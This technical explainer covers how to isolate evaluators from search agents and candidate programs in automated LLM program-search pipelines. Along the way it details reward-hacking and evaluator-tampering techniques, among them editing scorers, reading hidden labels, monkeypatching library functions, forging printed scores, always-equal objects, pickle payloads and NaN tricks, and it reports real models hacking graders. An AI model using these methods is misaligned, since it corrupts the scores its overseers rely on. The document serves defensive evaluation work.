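# Evaluator isolation in automated search pipelines: read-only files, separate processes, network denial and private test data

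## The search loop and what isolation has to protect

An automated search pipeline is a loop in which a language model writes many programs, a computer runs and scores each one, and the scores determine what the model works on next. Researchers use such pipelines for problems where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, such as packing circles into a square or speeding up a piece of code. Each program submitted for scoring is a candidate, and the evaluator is all the code and data that turn a candidate into a score. Evaluator isolation means keeping that code and data out of reach of whatever writes and runs the candidates. It is needed because the loop keeps the programs that score highest, whether they do the task better or raise their score without doing it. The second case is usually called reward hacking.

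### One turn of the loop

The recipe goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, applied to open problems in combinatorics. The user supplies a first program, which can be trivial, and a function called `evaluate`, which scores solutions. The pipeline then draws two earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and pastes them into a prompt in order of score. The model writes the next version, and a worker machine runs it on a set of inputs and computes its score. The pipeline discards programs that crash, run too long or return something invalid, and stores the rest with their scores in the database for later turns. The published results took about a million samples from the model. They included a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with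 no three on a line, larger than any mathematicians had previously found.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) scaled up the same loop. It changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines, where FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines, and its evaluations can run for hours. The core still fits in six lines of code, which sample a parent program, build a prompt, generate an edit, apply it, execute the evaluator and store the result. The user typically provides the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025), so the whole search often depends on new code written for a single problem.

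From here on, the archive is the database of past candidates, and the visible score is the number returned to the search.

### From a model call to an agent with a shell

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model returns text and the pipeline's own code does the rest. In 2026, several groups replaced the model with a coding agent, a language model that works over many steps and has its own directory of files and a shell for running other programs. An agent that writes the candidates is called the search agent.

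The reason for the change is performance. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compares an agent-based system, Vesper, with OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve that uses single model calls. The task was to maximize the sum of the radii of 26 circles packed into a unit square. With the same model and 40 million tokens each, OpenEvolve reached 2.54142 after producing 1,510 candidates, while Vesper reached 2.63599 with 452. The comparison covers one task with two runs per setting, but the gap is large for this problem.

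Some systems also let the model choose which earlier attempts to build on. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits each turn into four stages: retrieve, propose, evaluate and update. In a fixed pipeline, the model mostly just proposes candidates. In CORAL, the agents also decide which earlier attempts to read, when to ask for a score and what to write down for later. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), the agent similarly queries a database of every past candidate, runs its own experiments and submits a file to a server that returns the score.

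Whether the model has a shell matters more for isolation than how parents are chosen. A model that only returns text can affect the evaluator only through the candidate, whereas an agent with a shell can open, edit or delete any file its account permits, even before a candidate exists. In Vesper, the starting branch contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, and each agent gets its own working copy of a branch. The separate copies stop parallel agents from overwriting each other's files, but they don't stop an agent from reading or changing the evaluation code in its own copy.

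### Two untrusted parties

The pipeline therefore has to guard against both the search agent and the candidate program, which often run in different places. The agent works for minutes or hours before scoring and usually needs a network connection to reach its model. The candidate runs during scoring, on the evaluator's side, and must receive the test inputs.

Isolation has to cover the candidate program as well as the agent that writes it, and the candidate is easy to overlook. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe this gap in EPLB, a load-balancing task in which a candidate must plan for the next recorded workload without knowing it. The agent's sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, blocked access to the workload data. But the candidate ran outside that sandbox, where the file was readable, so the agent could use the data by writing a program that read it. Farahbakhsh and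 colleagues found that candidates which read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44.

### What an operating system can keep apart

The defences rely on a few ordinary features of operating systems. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to memory, files and devices.

A process is a running program together with its memory. The kernel keeps the memory of different processes separate, so code in one process cannot ordinarily change the variables of another. Code within the same process is not separated in this way. In Python, for example, any code that a program loads can replace functions elsewhere in that program.

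Every process runs under a user account, and the permissions on each file determine which accounts may read or change it. Two processes under the same account have the same rights, so splitting a program into two processes protects its memory but not its files, unless the second process runs under a different account. An administrator account (root on Linux) overrides most file permissions.

Mounting a directory attaches it at some point in the tree of files that a process can reach. A read-only mount allows reading and blocks writing.

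A container is a group of processes that the kernel confines to their own file tree, process list, and network connection, if any. Docker and Podman are common tools for making containers. If nobody mounts a directory into a container, that directory has no path there, so code inside cannot open it by guessing its name. However, containers on one machine share its kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let code escape.

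A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. Code that compromises that kernel must still get past the software that runs the virtual machine. This extra boundary uses more memory and makes start-up slower. Either kind of environment can serve as a sandbox.

### An unprotected layout

Suppose a search agent is looking for a good classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and then assigns labels to new ones. Everything sits in one directory, which the agent can write to:

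```
search/
  candidate.py       the classifier, written by the search agent
  evaluate.py        runs candidate.py and prints its accuracy
  train.csv          training examples with labels
  test_inputs.csv    1,000 test inputs
  test_labels.csv    the 1,000 correct labels
```

The evaluator is short (`load` is a helper that reads a file into a list):

```
import candidate

model   = candidate.train("train.csv")
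guesses = candidate.predict(model, load("test_inputs.csv"))
labels  = load("test_labels.csv")
print(sum(g == y for g, y in zip(guesses, labels)) / 1000)
```

A classifier that gets 870 of the 1,000 inputs right scores 0.870. The loop reads the printed score and stores it in the archive. In this setup, the runner and the scorer share one process. The runner executes the candidate and collects its output, and the scorer compares that output with trusted data and computes the score. The search agent runs under the same user account as both.

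This is a natural way to set up a machine-learning experiment, and published systems resemble it. The experimental workspace in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) holds a training script, an evaluation script and the data, and in its unprotected mode the agent may edit all of them. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with an image classifier whose `evaluate` function is in the same file as the code under search, with comments marking the blocks that the model should change. Such comments would not prevent an agent with shell access from editing code outside those blocks.

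Two properties can fail in this directory. Integrity means that the evaluator computes the score as its author intended, from the intended data. Secrecy means that the private test data, here the labels, stay unknown to the search agent and the candidate. Evaluator tampering breaks integrity by changing the code or data behind the score, and leakage is a breach of secrecy. Atinafu and Cohen make nearly the same distinction and tested defences against each separately. Tampering with evaluation state and reading hidden answers are also the two examples *BenchShield* (2026) gives of what tool-using agents routinely do across coding, terminal, web and desktop benchmarks.

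Crossing the two parties with the two properties gives most of what can go wrong:

| | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent, before scoring | Edits `evaluate.py`, or swaps the hard test inputs for easy ones | Reads `test_labels.csv` and writes the answers into `candidate.py` |
| Candidate, during scoring | Replaces the scorer's functions in memory, or prints its own number and exits | Opens `test_labels.csv` and returns the contents as its guesses |

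A candidate can also rewrite `evaluate.py` while it runs. Python has already loaded the file by then, so the current score doesn't change. The altered file is used to score every candidate after that, including those that do the task properly.

Leakage can happen without bad intent. An agent looking for more training data may load every CSV file in the directory, including the test labels.

The two kinds of failure also require different recoveries. After tampering, the operator can restore the original `evaluate.py` and test files and rescore the archived programs, which removes the inflated scores. After a leak, rescoring gives the same result. A candidate that contains the 1,000 labels matches all of them, so its score of 1.000 is computed correctly but doesn't measure how the classifier would do on new inputs. The operator needs fresh test data to measure that.

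Tasks differ in how much secrecy they need. FunSearch's point sets and the circle packings need no hidden answers, because anyone can check a solution against the rules of the problem, so integrity is nearly their only concern. Evaluating a classifier requires both secrecy and integrity. Integrity also depends on more than one file. *BenchShield* counts every component on the path that produces the score as part of what a benchmark must protect. In the example, that path includes the two test files, the libraries that `evaluate.py` imports and the text output that contains the score.

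### How selection multiplies one inflated score

A false score spoils only one result in a single test, but in a search loop it also affects later candidates, because the prompt for each new candidate contains its parent's code. The descendants of an exploit tend to inherit it, score just as high, and become parents themselves, until copies of the exploit fill the archive.

FunSearch's selection rule shows how fast this can go. The database groups programs with identical results into clusters and picks cluster $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

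$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. Take ten clusters, nine at 0.87 and one that copied the labels and scored 1.00, and set $T$ to 0.1 for illustration. The exploit then receives 29% of the draws, against 10% under an even choice. In FunSearch the temperature falls as programs accumulate, before it resets, and at $T = 0.05$ the share is 60%. Copied labels can at least never score above 1.00. An edited evaluator has no such ceiling: if it prints 2.00, the exploit takes more than 99.9% of the draws even at the higher temperature.

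FunSearch at first limits the damage by splitting its programs into populations, called islands, that evolve separately. But every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. An island with an unbeatable score always survives. On average, the number of islands with the exploit doubles at each reset until half of the islands have it, and the next reset then copies it to the rest. With ten islands, this takes roughly four resets, or sixteen hours.

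OpenEvolve's settings, which Vesper shares, are harsher. Each of the five islands holds at most five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top fifth of an island by score, which is a single program on an island of five. Every 50 candidates, the system also copies the best programs to the neighbouring islands, so an exploit in one of them can reach all five islands within 100 candidates. Each turn can also use a lot of compute, since Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating one candidate.

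The harm to a real search is less certain than the arithmetic implies. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one inflated score can make the rest of a search effectively meaningless. In their circle-packing runs without a check for exploits, the highest recorded score passed ten billion, while the best genuine value is about 2.636. Yet after they discarded the impossible scores, the best remaining packing in those runs scored 2.63599, the same as the model's best with the check on. This is weak evidence because there were only two runs per setting, and the agents may have found the good packings before the exploit spread.

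High scores still steer the search when agents choose which attempts to build on. When an agent in CORAL has made five submissions without beating its own best, the system interrupts it with a prompt to try a different approach, inspect the top three attempts and restart from the best-scoring one. If that agent once scored 1.000 with copied labels, no genuine classifier can beat its best. Every later submission then counts as a failure to improve, and every fifth one triggers a prompt that points back to the copied labels. The agent may well recognise the trick when it reads the old code and leave it alone, but it would have to disobey its prompt to do so.

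## Read-only evaluator files and clean copies

In the example directory, the search agent can make `evaluate.py` print any score, because it can write to the file. Ordinary file permissions are a weak fix. The agent runs under the account that owns the file, so it can always make the file writable again. Even if another account owned `evaluate.py`, the agent could delete it and create a new file with the same name, because on Linux deleting a file normally requires write permission on its directory, not on the file itself.

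### How a read-only mount works

A read-only mount places the restriction on the mount instead of on each file. When a process tries to open a file for writing, the kernel checks the mount that the file's path runs through. If that mount is read-only, the attempt fails whatever the file's permissions are, even for root.

The read-only flag applies to the mount, not to the files. A bind mount, which attaches an existing directory at a second path, can be read-only while the original path stays writable. The operator can therefore still fix a bug in the evaluator from outside the sandbox, but the agent must have no other path to the directory.

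To clear the read-only flag, a process has to change the list of mounts, which requires the administrative privilege `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Docker containers lack this privilege by default, but the `--privileged` option grants it. Access to Docker's control socket is just as dangerous, because a process can use it to start a new container with any directory mounted writable.

On many systems, an ordinary process can also become root inside a restricted environment of its own. Such an environment can have its own mount namespace, which is a private list of mounts for a group of processes. According to the Linux manual's *mount_namespaces(7)* page, a less privileged namespace receives a copy of the existing mounts, but no process in it can clear their read-only flags. In the page's demonstration, a process that is root only in the new namespace tries to make an inherited read-only mount writable,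 and the kernel returns "permission denied".

That process can still mount another file on top of the protected one. The Linux manual gives an example with the system's password file, in which a program in the new namespace reads the text `aaaaa` instead of the file's contents. The original file is unchanged, and processes outside the namespace still read it. Mounting a file over `evaluate.py` therefore affects the score only if scoring starts inside the agent's namespace.

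The directories above a mount also need protection. Suppose the evaluator's mount is at `/work/project/evaluator` and the agent can write to `/work`. The kernel blocks the agent from renaming or deleting `evaluator` because it is a mount point, but the agent can rename `project` and create a new `project/evaluator` with its own `evaluate.py`. The pipeline then runs the agent's `evaluate.py`, while the protected files remain unchanged under the renamed directory.

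If a file is a mount point in one container's mount namespace and an ordinary file in another's, a process in the second container with the usual permissions can delete the file, which also removes the mount from the first. Before Linux 3.18, the deletion failed with an error. An operator can lose the read-only protection this way by mounting `evaluate.py` read-only in the scoring container but leaving its directory writable in the agent's container.

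Mounting a directory read-only doesn't automatically make other mounts below it read-only, so a writable cache mounted inside the evaluator's directory stays writable. Linux 5.12 added a system call that can set the read-only flag on a whole tree of mounts, but not every tool uses it. The simplest solution is to give the evaluator its own top-level path, with no writable directory above it and nothing else mounted inside.

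### The example with a read-only evaluator

The operator splits the old directory in two:

```
/work/                 writable
  candidate.py
  train.csv
/evaluator/            read-only
  evaluate.py
  test_inputs.csv
  test_labels.csv
```

One command then starts the agent's container with both parts:

```
docker run --user 1000 \
  -v /srv/run1/work:/work \
  -v /srv/run1/evaluator:/evaluator:ro \
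  agent-image
```

The `:ro` makes the second mount read-only, and `--user 1000` runs the agent under an ordinary account. The agent can still read `evaluate.py` and run it on a draft, but trying to edit it fails with "Read-only file system". The agent also can't swap the hard test inputs for easy ones, because they are in the same directory. A candidate that runs in this container, or in one with the same mounts, can't rewrite `evaluate.py` for later runs.

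These measures add almost no run-time overhead. The usual problem is that evaluators that write logs or temporary files beside their own code now need a separate writable directory for them.

### Hash checks, restored files and clean copies

A pipeline can let the agent edit anything in its workspace and handle the edits at scoring time instead of blocking them. The table shows what happens if the agent edits `evaluate.py` to print 2.00 and then submits a classifier whose correct score is 0.870.

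| Protection | The edit | The score |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mount | Fails at once | 0.870 |
| Hash check before scoring | Succeeds, and the check detects it | None, until the pipeline gets the original file |
| Restoring before scoring | Succeeds, and lasts until the pipeline overwrites it | 0.870 |
| Clean copy outside the workspace | Succeeds, but only in the agent's copy | 0.870 |

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string. The operator records the hash of `evaluate.py` before the run and keeps it where the agent can't write. The pipeline computes the hash again each time before it scores, and a different string means the file has changed.

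At that point the pipeline has an altered file and no score. It can reject the candidate, but this discards a good classifier if the agent merely ran a code formatter over the whole directory. It can instead score with a restored copy of the original file, but then the restored copy is what makes the score correct, and the hash only triggers the restoration.

A matching hash doesn't guarantee a correct score, because it covers only the file's contents at the moment of the check. A background process that the agent left running could swap the file after the check. A candidate running in the scorer's process can replace functions in memory without changing any file on disk. Libraries and test files need their own hashes. Hash checks also don't detect bugs that were already in the evaluator. When Qu and colleagues reused a published set of evaluators for CORAL, they found one that gave positive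 scores to invalid transaction schedules.

Hashes are more useful for recording attempts to change the evaluator. If the pipeline scores from a clean copy, an edit in the workspace doesn't affect the score, so the operator may never notice it. Hashing the workspace copy as well shows which agents changed it, and their other submissions deserve a closer look.

Restoring means overwriting the evaluator's files from a trusted source before each scoring run. This removes edits but not new files the agent added beside them, and a background process can still interfere between the restore and the run.

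*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines restoring files with stronger measures. Several language models plan experiments, and a coding agent carries them out in a workspace. The evaluators run outside that workspace and the agents have no access to the scoring files, but the pipeline still restores those files before each validation. In the game-theory tasks, a submitted strategy plays an opponent program over 10,000 simulations of 10 rounds, and the evaluator also builds a fresh directory for every scoring. The fresh directory probably matters most where the strategy, opponent and scorer have to run side by side, since one strategy could otherwise leave altered files for the next.

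A false score can do more damage in MELD than in most pipelines. MELD trains its planning models on the scores during the run, so an exploit would change the models as well as the archive, although the models are reset for the next task. Tang and colleagues don't measure how much the protection helps, because their ablations vary which models learn and keep the evaluator the same.

For a clean copy, the pipeline takes only the submitted file from the workspace and puts it beside evaluator files from a source that the agent can't write to:

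```
cp -r /trusted/evaluator  /scoring/run_0412
cp /work/candidate.py     /scoring/run_0412/
```

Everything else that the agent wrote stays behind, including the added files that restoring would miss. Before copying, the pipeline should check that `candidate.py` is an ordinary file. If it is a symbolic link (a pointer to another file), the copy command follows it with the pipeline's permissions and could bring a private file into the scoring directory. Copying a large test set for every candidate is slow, so an operator may prefer to copy only the code and attach the data through a read-only mount. Projects with several source files also need an agreed list of the files the agent submits.

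CORAL comes close to this arrangement. At the start of a run, it copies the evaluator's code, which it calls the grader, into a private directory. When an agent asks for a score, the system commits the agent's working files, loads the grader from that directory and runs it with a time limit, 300 seconds by default. The agent gets back a score and written feedback. CORAL makes the copy once per run rather than once per scoring, so if an agent managed to change the copy, every later score in that run would be affected.

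Qu and colleagues describe the private directory as inaccessible to agents, but in their list of safeguards they don't name the mechanism that blocks access. Every agent has a shell, and a file in its workspace records the path of the shared directory, which contains the private directory. An agent that looks for the grader can easily locate it, so the protection depends on the permissions or mounts that restrict access.

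### What write protection leaves open

A score depends on more than the evaluator's own files. The agent can read everything on a read-only mount, which in the new layout still includes `test_labels.csv`.

The evaluator also loads code from outside its directory. `evaluate.py` has to import the candidate from `/work`, so the operator may add `/work` to the directories that Python searches for modules. Python uses the first match, so if `/work` comes before the standard library, a file there with the same name as a library module replaces that module inside the evaluator. Test tools can have a similar weakness, because many automatically load settings and helper files from the directory where they start. The operator can prevent most of these problems by starting the evaluator in its own directory and loading the candidate by its exact path.

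When a script calls a program by name, the system also searches a list of directories in order, so an agent that can write to a directory near the front can choose what runs. The pipeline can prevent this by setting the list itself and calling programs by their full paths.

Finally, an agent may be able to change a score after the evaluator has computed it correctly. CORAL writes each result to a file in a public directory and links that directory into every agent's workspace, so that agents can work with past attempts using their normal file tools. The code that tracks each agent's best score checks the same directory every five seconds. Unless permissions prevent it, an agent could alter its record without finding the grader. A safer design keeps the authoritative scores where only the pipeline can write and gives agents read-only access.

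File protection also can't help while the candidate and the scorer share a process, which is a reason to run the scorer elsewhere.

### Whether the search agent should see the evaluator

An operator who can make the evaluator read-only can usually also hide it, by not mounting it in the agent's sandbox. But then the agent can't see the exact definition of the task, including the input format, the tolerance for rounding errors, the time limit and what makes a solution invalid. An agent that can read the code wastes fewer submissions on misunderstandings, and one that can run it can find its own mistakes before asking for a score. However, an agent that can read the code can also see which conditions its author forgot to check.

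*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested the effects of hiding tests and of making them read-only. It gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating, and compares the results with performance on the original, solvable tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped models from passing by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected values.

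*ImpossibleBench* recommends either hiding the tests or making them read-only. Its tasks differ from a search pipeline, where an agent receives a score for every submission and can use hundreds of these scores to learn about a hidden evaluator. The near-zero figure may therefore be too optimistic for a long search.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), METR found that the models used tricks such as replacing the grader's functions while it ran. The models could see the scoring function on certain tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and they hacked the score in every attempt at those tasks. This is a reason for concern about visible scoring code, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison that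 changes only visibility, because the tasks may have been easy to exploit for other reasons.

CORAL replaces the grader's code with a written description. Each task comes with a full problem statement and, where useful, tips about scoring. For one mathematical task, the tips include the conditions the grader checks and the fact that it recomputes the final value itself. CORAL achieved the best final score on all 11 tasks in its main comparison, so strong results are possible with a hidden grader, although Qu and colleagues didn't compare it with a visible one.

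Descriptions can also stop matching the code. In that mathematical task, the tips give a time limit of 1,100 seconds, but the configuration sets the grader's limit to 600. An agent that trusted the tips could lose a slow but valid solution and have no way of finding out why.

For the classifier, a one-paragraph description of the evaluator is probably enough. The agent needs to know which two functions it must supply, the format of the inputs and that the score is accuracy. Showing the code makes more sense when a task has many rules about valid solutions. An operator can then give the agent a practice evaluator with sample data and keep the official scoring version elsewhere. If both versions omit the same check, the practice version would still reveal the omission.

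### Restricting which code may change

Some pipelines limit which lines of a program the model may change. In AlphaEvolve, users mark those lines as an `EVOLVE-BLOCK`. Google Cloud's guidance for these users, *Reward hacking prevention*, advises them to check that the code outside the block is unchanged. They can compare the text directly, or they can ignore reformatting by comparing syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its spacing and comments. The guidance also recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see.

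Comparing the text, like checking a hash, detects a change but doesn't undo it. A pipeline can instead insert only the marked block from the submission into a clean copy of the rest, so changes outside the block don't affect the score.

Code inside the block can still interfere with the rest of the program when it runs. Google Cloud therefore also recommends rejecting any program whose syntax tree contains certain names, including `os`, `sys`, `exec` and `setattr`. This filter is crude because legitimate programs use some of these names and Python has other routes to the same functions. The page also recommends checking behaviour by running the function twice on the same input and comparing the outputs, suspecting a hard-coded answer if evaluation takes only microseconds, and validating the winning programs on held-out data afterwards. It gives no figures on how well any of these checks work.

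The best evidence for restricting edits comes from *Let the Barbarians In* by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025). They ran OpenEvolve and two similar pipelines on ten problems in computer systems research, and observed more frequent and subtler reward hacking when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only scoped edits. In Prism, a task about placing AI models on GPUs, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the new program bypassed the limit by catching the resulting error and continuing. In Cloudcast, which plans data transfers between clouds, the model was supposed to improve only the path-finding function, but with full rewrites it produced a program that cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

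Cheng and colleagues support the general claim with these two cases and no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. Both cases also suggest a second remedy, which is to move the checks into the evaluator. The model could remove the memory limit only because the limit was in a file it could rewrite. An evaluator that recomputed memory use from the proposed placement, using a limit in its own protected files, would reject the program however the model had edited it. Similarly, the evaluator could check for itself that all the data arrived.

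Scoped edits rule out some good solutions that need a different program structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with scoped edits and moving to full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Before that move, they recommend removing any code from the file that the model has no reason to change. If the search agent has a shell, the pipeline can enforce the limit on edits only at submission.

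## Separate processes for the candidate and the score

Read-only mounts and clean copies protect the evaluator's files, but in the classifier example the candidate still runs in the same process as the scorer. Running the candidate in a separate process fixes this, whether that is a plain child process or one inside a container or virtual machine. The table shows what a hostile candidate can still reach in each case, assuming the scorer and its files stay outside the candidate's process, container or virtual machine.

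| Where the candidate runs | Scorer's memory | Files | Other processes | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the scorer's process | All of it | Everything the scorer can open | All under the same account | Shared |
| In a child process, same account | None on many systems, but this depends on a setting | Everything the scorer can open | Can stop them and read their environment variables | Shared |
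| In a separate container | None | Only what the operator mounts | Only those in the container | Shared |
| In a virtual machine | None | Only what the operator passes in | Only those in the virtual machine | Its own |

Running the whole evaluator in a container protects the machine, but it does not protect the score if the candidate and the scorer still share a process.

### One process for everything

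Farahbakhsh and colleagues found this weakness when they adapted evaluators from earlier work for their search system, AgentDiscover. They call it candidate-controlled scoring and list four affected tasks. In one of them, Signal Processing, the score depends partly on a correlation that the evaluator computes with the library function `pearsonr`. One candidate replaced `pearsonr` with a function that always returned $10^9$ and received a score of $2 \times 10^8$. With the corrected evaluator, their best candidate scored 0.7948.

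Another candidate printed `{"score": 1e9}` and exited. The evaluator normally reported its result as printed text, so the pipeline accepted the candidate's line as the score. The classifier example has the same flaw.

The example has a less obvious flaw in `g == y`, which compares a guess with a label. The candidate supplies `g`, and in Python an object's class can define what `==` does. A candidate could return 1,000 objects that count as equal to everything and score 1.000, without reading the labels or replacing a function. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have used this trick on real tests. It also describes a case from METR in which a model searched the call stack, the chain of functions currently running, and took the answer that the scorer had already computed.

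An evaluator's developer can block such tricks one at a time, for example by saving a private reference to `pearsonr` or converting every guess to a plain string. But no boundary separates the candidate's code from the scorer inside a Python process, so the developer would have to anticipate every function and object that the scorer depends on. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe what the evaluators accepted, but not how often search agents attempted it.

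### A child process under the same account

A child process has its own memory, so replacing `pearsonr` there doesn't affect the scorer. The parent can also stop a child that runs too long, and it keeps running if the child crashes.

A child process started with `fork`, the traditional method on Linux, gets a copy of the parent's memory, including any labels the parent has already loaded. Python's `multiprocessing` library used `fork` by default on Linux until version 3.14. Starting a fresh Python interpreter for the child avoids the problem.

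The process boundary also has to fall between the candidate and the scorer. Qu and colleagues explain that CORAL runs each grader call in a child process and records a null score if the grader exceeds its time limit. This keeps a hanging grader from blocking the rest of the system, but it doesn't separate the candidate from the scorer, because a grader that imports the candidate shares the child process's memory with it.

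Because the child runs under the same account as the scorer, it can still open `test_labels.csv`. It can also stop other processes under that account and read their environment variables, where pipelines often keep the keys to model services. It may be able to read and change their memory too, because Linux can allow any process to debug another under the same account. Many distributions let a process debug only its own descendants, which protects the memory of a scorer that started the candidate, but an operator should check this setting.

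Running the candidate under a different account blocks most of these routes with little overhead. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build AI tools for biology, does this inside its scoring environment. The submitted tool makes its predictions under an unprivileged account that can't read the private answers. The evaluator then ends any remaining processes and calculates the final scores separately. In one task, generating protein backbones, the prediction process saves its output to files, and a trusted process evaluates them afterwards.

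Even when it runs under a separate account, the candidate can read any file that is open to all accounts, use shared temporary directories and see the list of running processes. A single wrong permission on the label file is enough to expose it.

### What the scorer should accept

Separate processes need a way to exchange results, and a poor choice can undo the separation. In LLM-SQL, another task that Farahbakhsh and colleagues adapted, the candidate reorders a table's rows. The scoring process received the candidate's table as a pickle file, Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions to call any function when it is loaded, so the candidate could run its own code inside the scoring process.

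Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed these evaluators by running the candidate separately and passing back only the proposed solution. They also restricted loading to the expected data types and computed the score in a process that never ran the candidate's code.

JSON is a good format for most results because it can hold only numbers, text, true and false, null, lists and named fields, and a standard reader never calls a function named in the file. Large arrays fit better in NumPy's format, which is safe as long as the scorer leaves `allow_pickle` off. Trained weights need more care because ordinary PyTorch checkpoints use pickle. The safetensors format holds only arrays and descriptive text.

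Even if the candidate's output arrives in a safe format, the scorer should check that every number is finite and within a sensible range before using it. Python's JSON reader accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with `NaN` is false. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator rejects a solution if `overlap > 0`. A radius of `NaN` makes the overlap `NaN` too, so the solution passes.

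The candidate's process must also send a solution across the boundary, not a verdict. Houlamy and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software. Its evaluator applies the agent's patch in a fresh container but then reads the verdict from the test log. A patch can print lines that look like passing tests, and the evaluator detects this only if the test command also exits with an error.

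Houlamy and colleagues built a framework called SplitBench around this distinction. One of its tasks asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives `ace`. The original test runs the expression and compares the result with `ace` in the same process as the agent's code. In SplitBench, an adapter program runs the expression in a container and returns the output. A trusted process outside the container holds the expected value and compares the two.

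SplitBench treats the adapter as hostile too, because the candidate can take it over. The adapter must return a single JSON value within a size limit, and a trusted copy of the format sets bounds on each field. The value contains no test identifier. SplitBench identifies the test by the container that returned the value, so a candidate can't pass off one test's result as another's.

The trusted process has its own time and memory limits. Houlamy and colleagues added the memory limit after a review found a scorer that allocated memory based on a number from the candidate, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

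SplitBench counts crashes, timeouts and malformed results as failures. Only an infrastructure fault, such as a container software failure, makes an attempt invalid. A search pipeline should make the same distinction. If it reran every candidate that crashed, a program with random behaviour could crash itself whenever a run was going badly and be rerun until one went well.

### A runner and a scorer for the classifier

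For the classifier, the operator can replace `evaluate.py` with a runner inside a container and a scorer outside it. The runner is short:

```
# runner.py, inside the candidate's container
import json, candidate

model   = candidate.train("/in/train.csv")
guesses = candidate.predict(model, load("/in/test_inputs.csv"))
with open("/out/guesses.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(guesses, f)
```

The pipeline prepares the container, waits for it and shuts it down:

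```
copy runner.py, candidate.py, train.csv and test_inputs.csv into in/
create an empty directory out/, limited to 1 MB

started  = clock()
box      = start_container(read_only="in/", writable="out/",
                           account="nobody", network=None,
                           memory="4 GB", max_processes=64)
finished = box.wait(seconds=300)
elapsed  = clock() - started
box.kill()                      # ends every process in the container

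if finished:
    run scorer.py in a new process, with time and memory limits
else:
    record(candidate, score=None, reason="timeout")
```

The scorer runs only after the container has gone:

```
# scorer.py, outside the container
text    = read_ordinary_file("out/guesses.json", max_bytes=50_000)
guesses = parse_json(text)
require(guesses is a list of 1,000 strings, each a known label)

labels  = load("/trusted/test_labels.csv")
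score   = sum(g == y for g, y in zip(guesses, labels)) / 1000
record(candidate, score, elapsed)
```

If a requirement fails or the scorer crashes, the pipeline records a failure. Only the trusted side can call `record`, which writes to an archive outside the container.

Replacing a function now changes only the candidate's own guesses. Printing a score does nothing because the pipeline ignores printed text. Exiting early leaves no file to score. The candidate can skip `predict` and write `guesses.json` itself, but it still has to put the right labels in the file. Objects that compare equal to everything fail because JSON can't represent them and the scorer accepts only strings.

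`read_ordinary_file` rejects symbolic links for the same reason that the pipeline checks `candidate.py` before making a clean copy. It also rejects named pipes, which could keep the scorer waiting forever for data.

A candidate can start a background process that outlives the main program. If the pipeline stops only the main program, the background process can still rewrite `guesses.json` while the scorer reads it, or slow down the next candidate. Stopping the whole process group helps, but a process can leave its group. A container with its own process list solves this, because when its first process ends, the kernel ends all the others. The pipeline therefore kills the container before reading the result, even when the runner finishes normally.

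*ReproBAIT* applies the same rule to the search agent. It stops the agent and all its background processes before evaluating the submitted tool, since a training process could otherwise keep improving the model after the agent's time runs out. It also compares hashes of the submitted files before and after evaluation and rejects any changes.

*Relic* (2026), which tests groups of agents in a simulated organisation, creates a new workspace for each scoring and hashes it before and after the run. It can run the evaluation in a container without network access or as a separate process on the host. It records which mode produced each score, which helps when comparing results because the two modes give different protection.

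If a task has several tests, one test can leave files behind for the next. Houlamy and colleagues found this in a Terminal-Bench task that asks for one program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python version first and then the compiled C version in the same environment. The Python code can therefore replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench starts each test in a fresh container. To save time, it does shared work, such as compiling, only once, before the candidate has seen any test inputs, and gives every test its own copy of the result.

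**Running time.** If speed counts towards the score, the pipeline should measure it with its own clock, as in the code above. A candidate that times itself can replace the clock function as easily as `pearsonr`. But the outside clock also includes the container's start-up time. If that varies between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, the pipeline can't rank programs that finish in a tenth of a second. To reduce the effect of this variation, it can give each program enough work to last a minute, or repeat the run and take the median.

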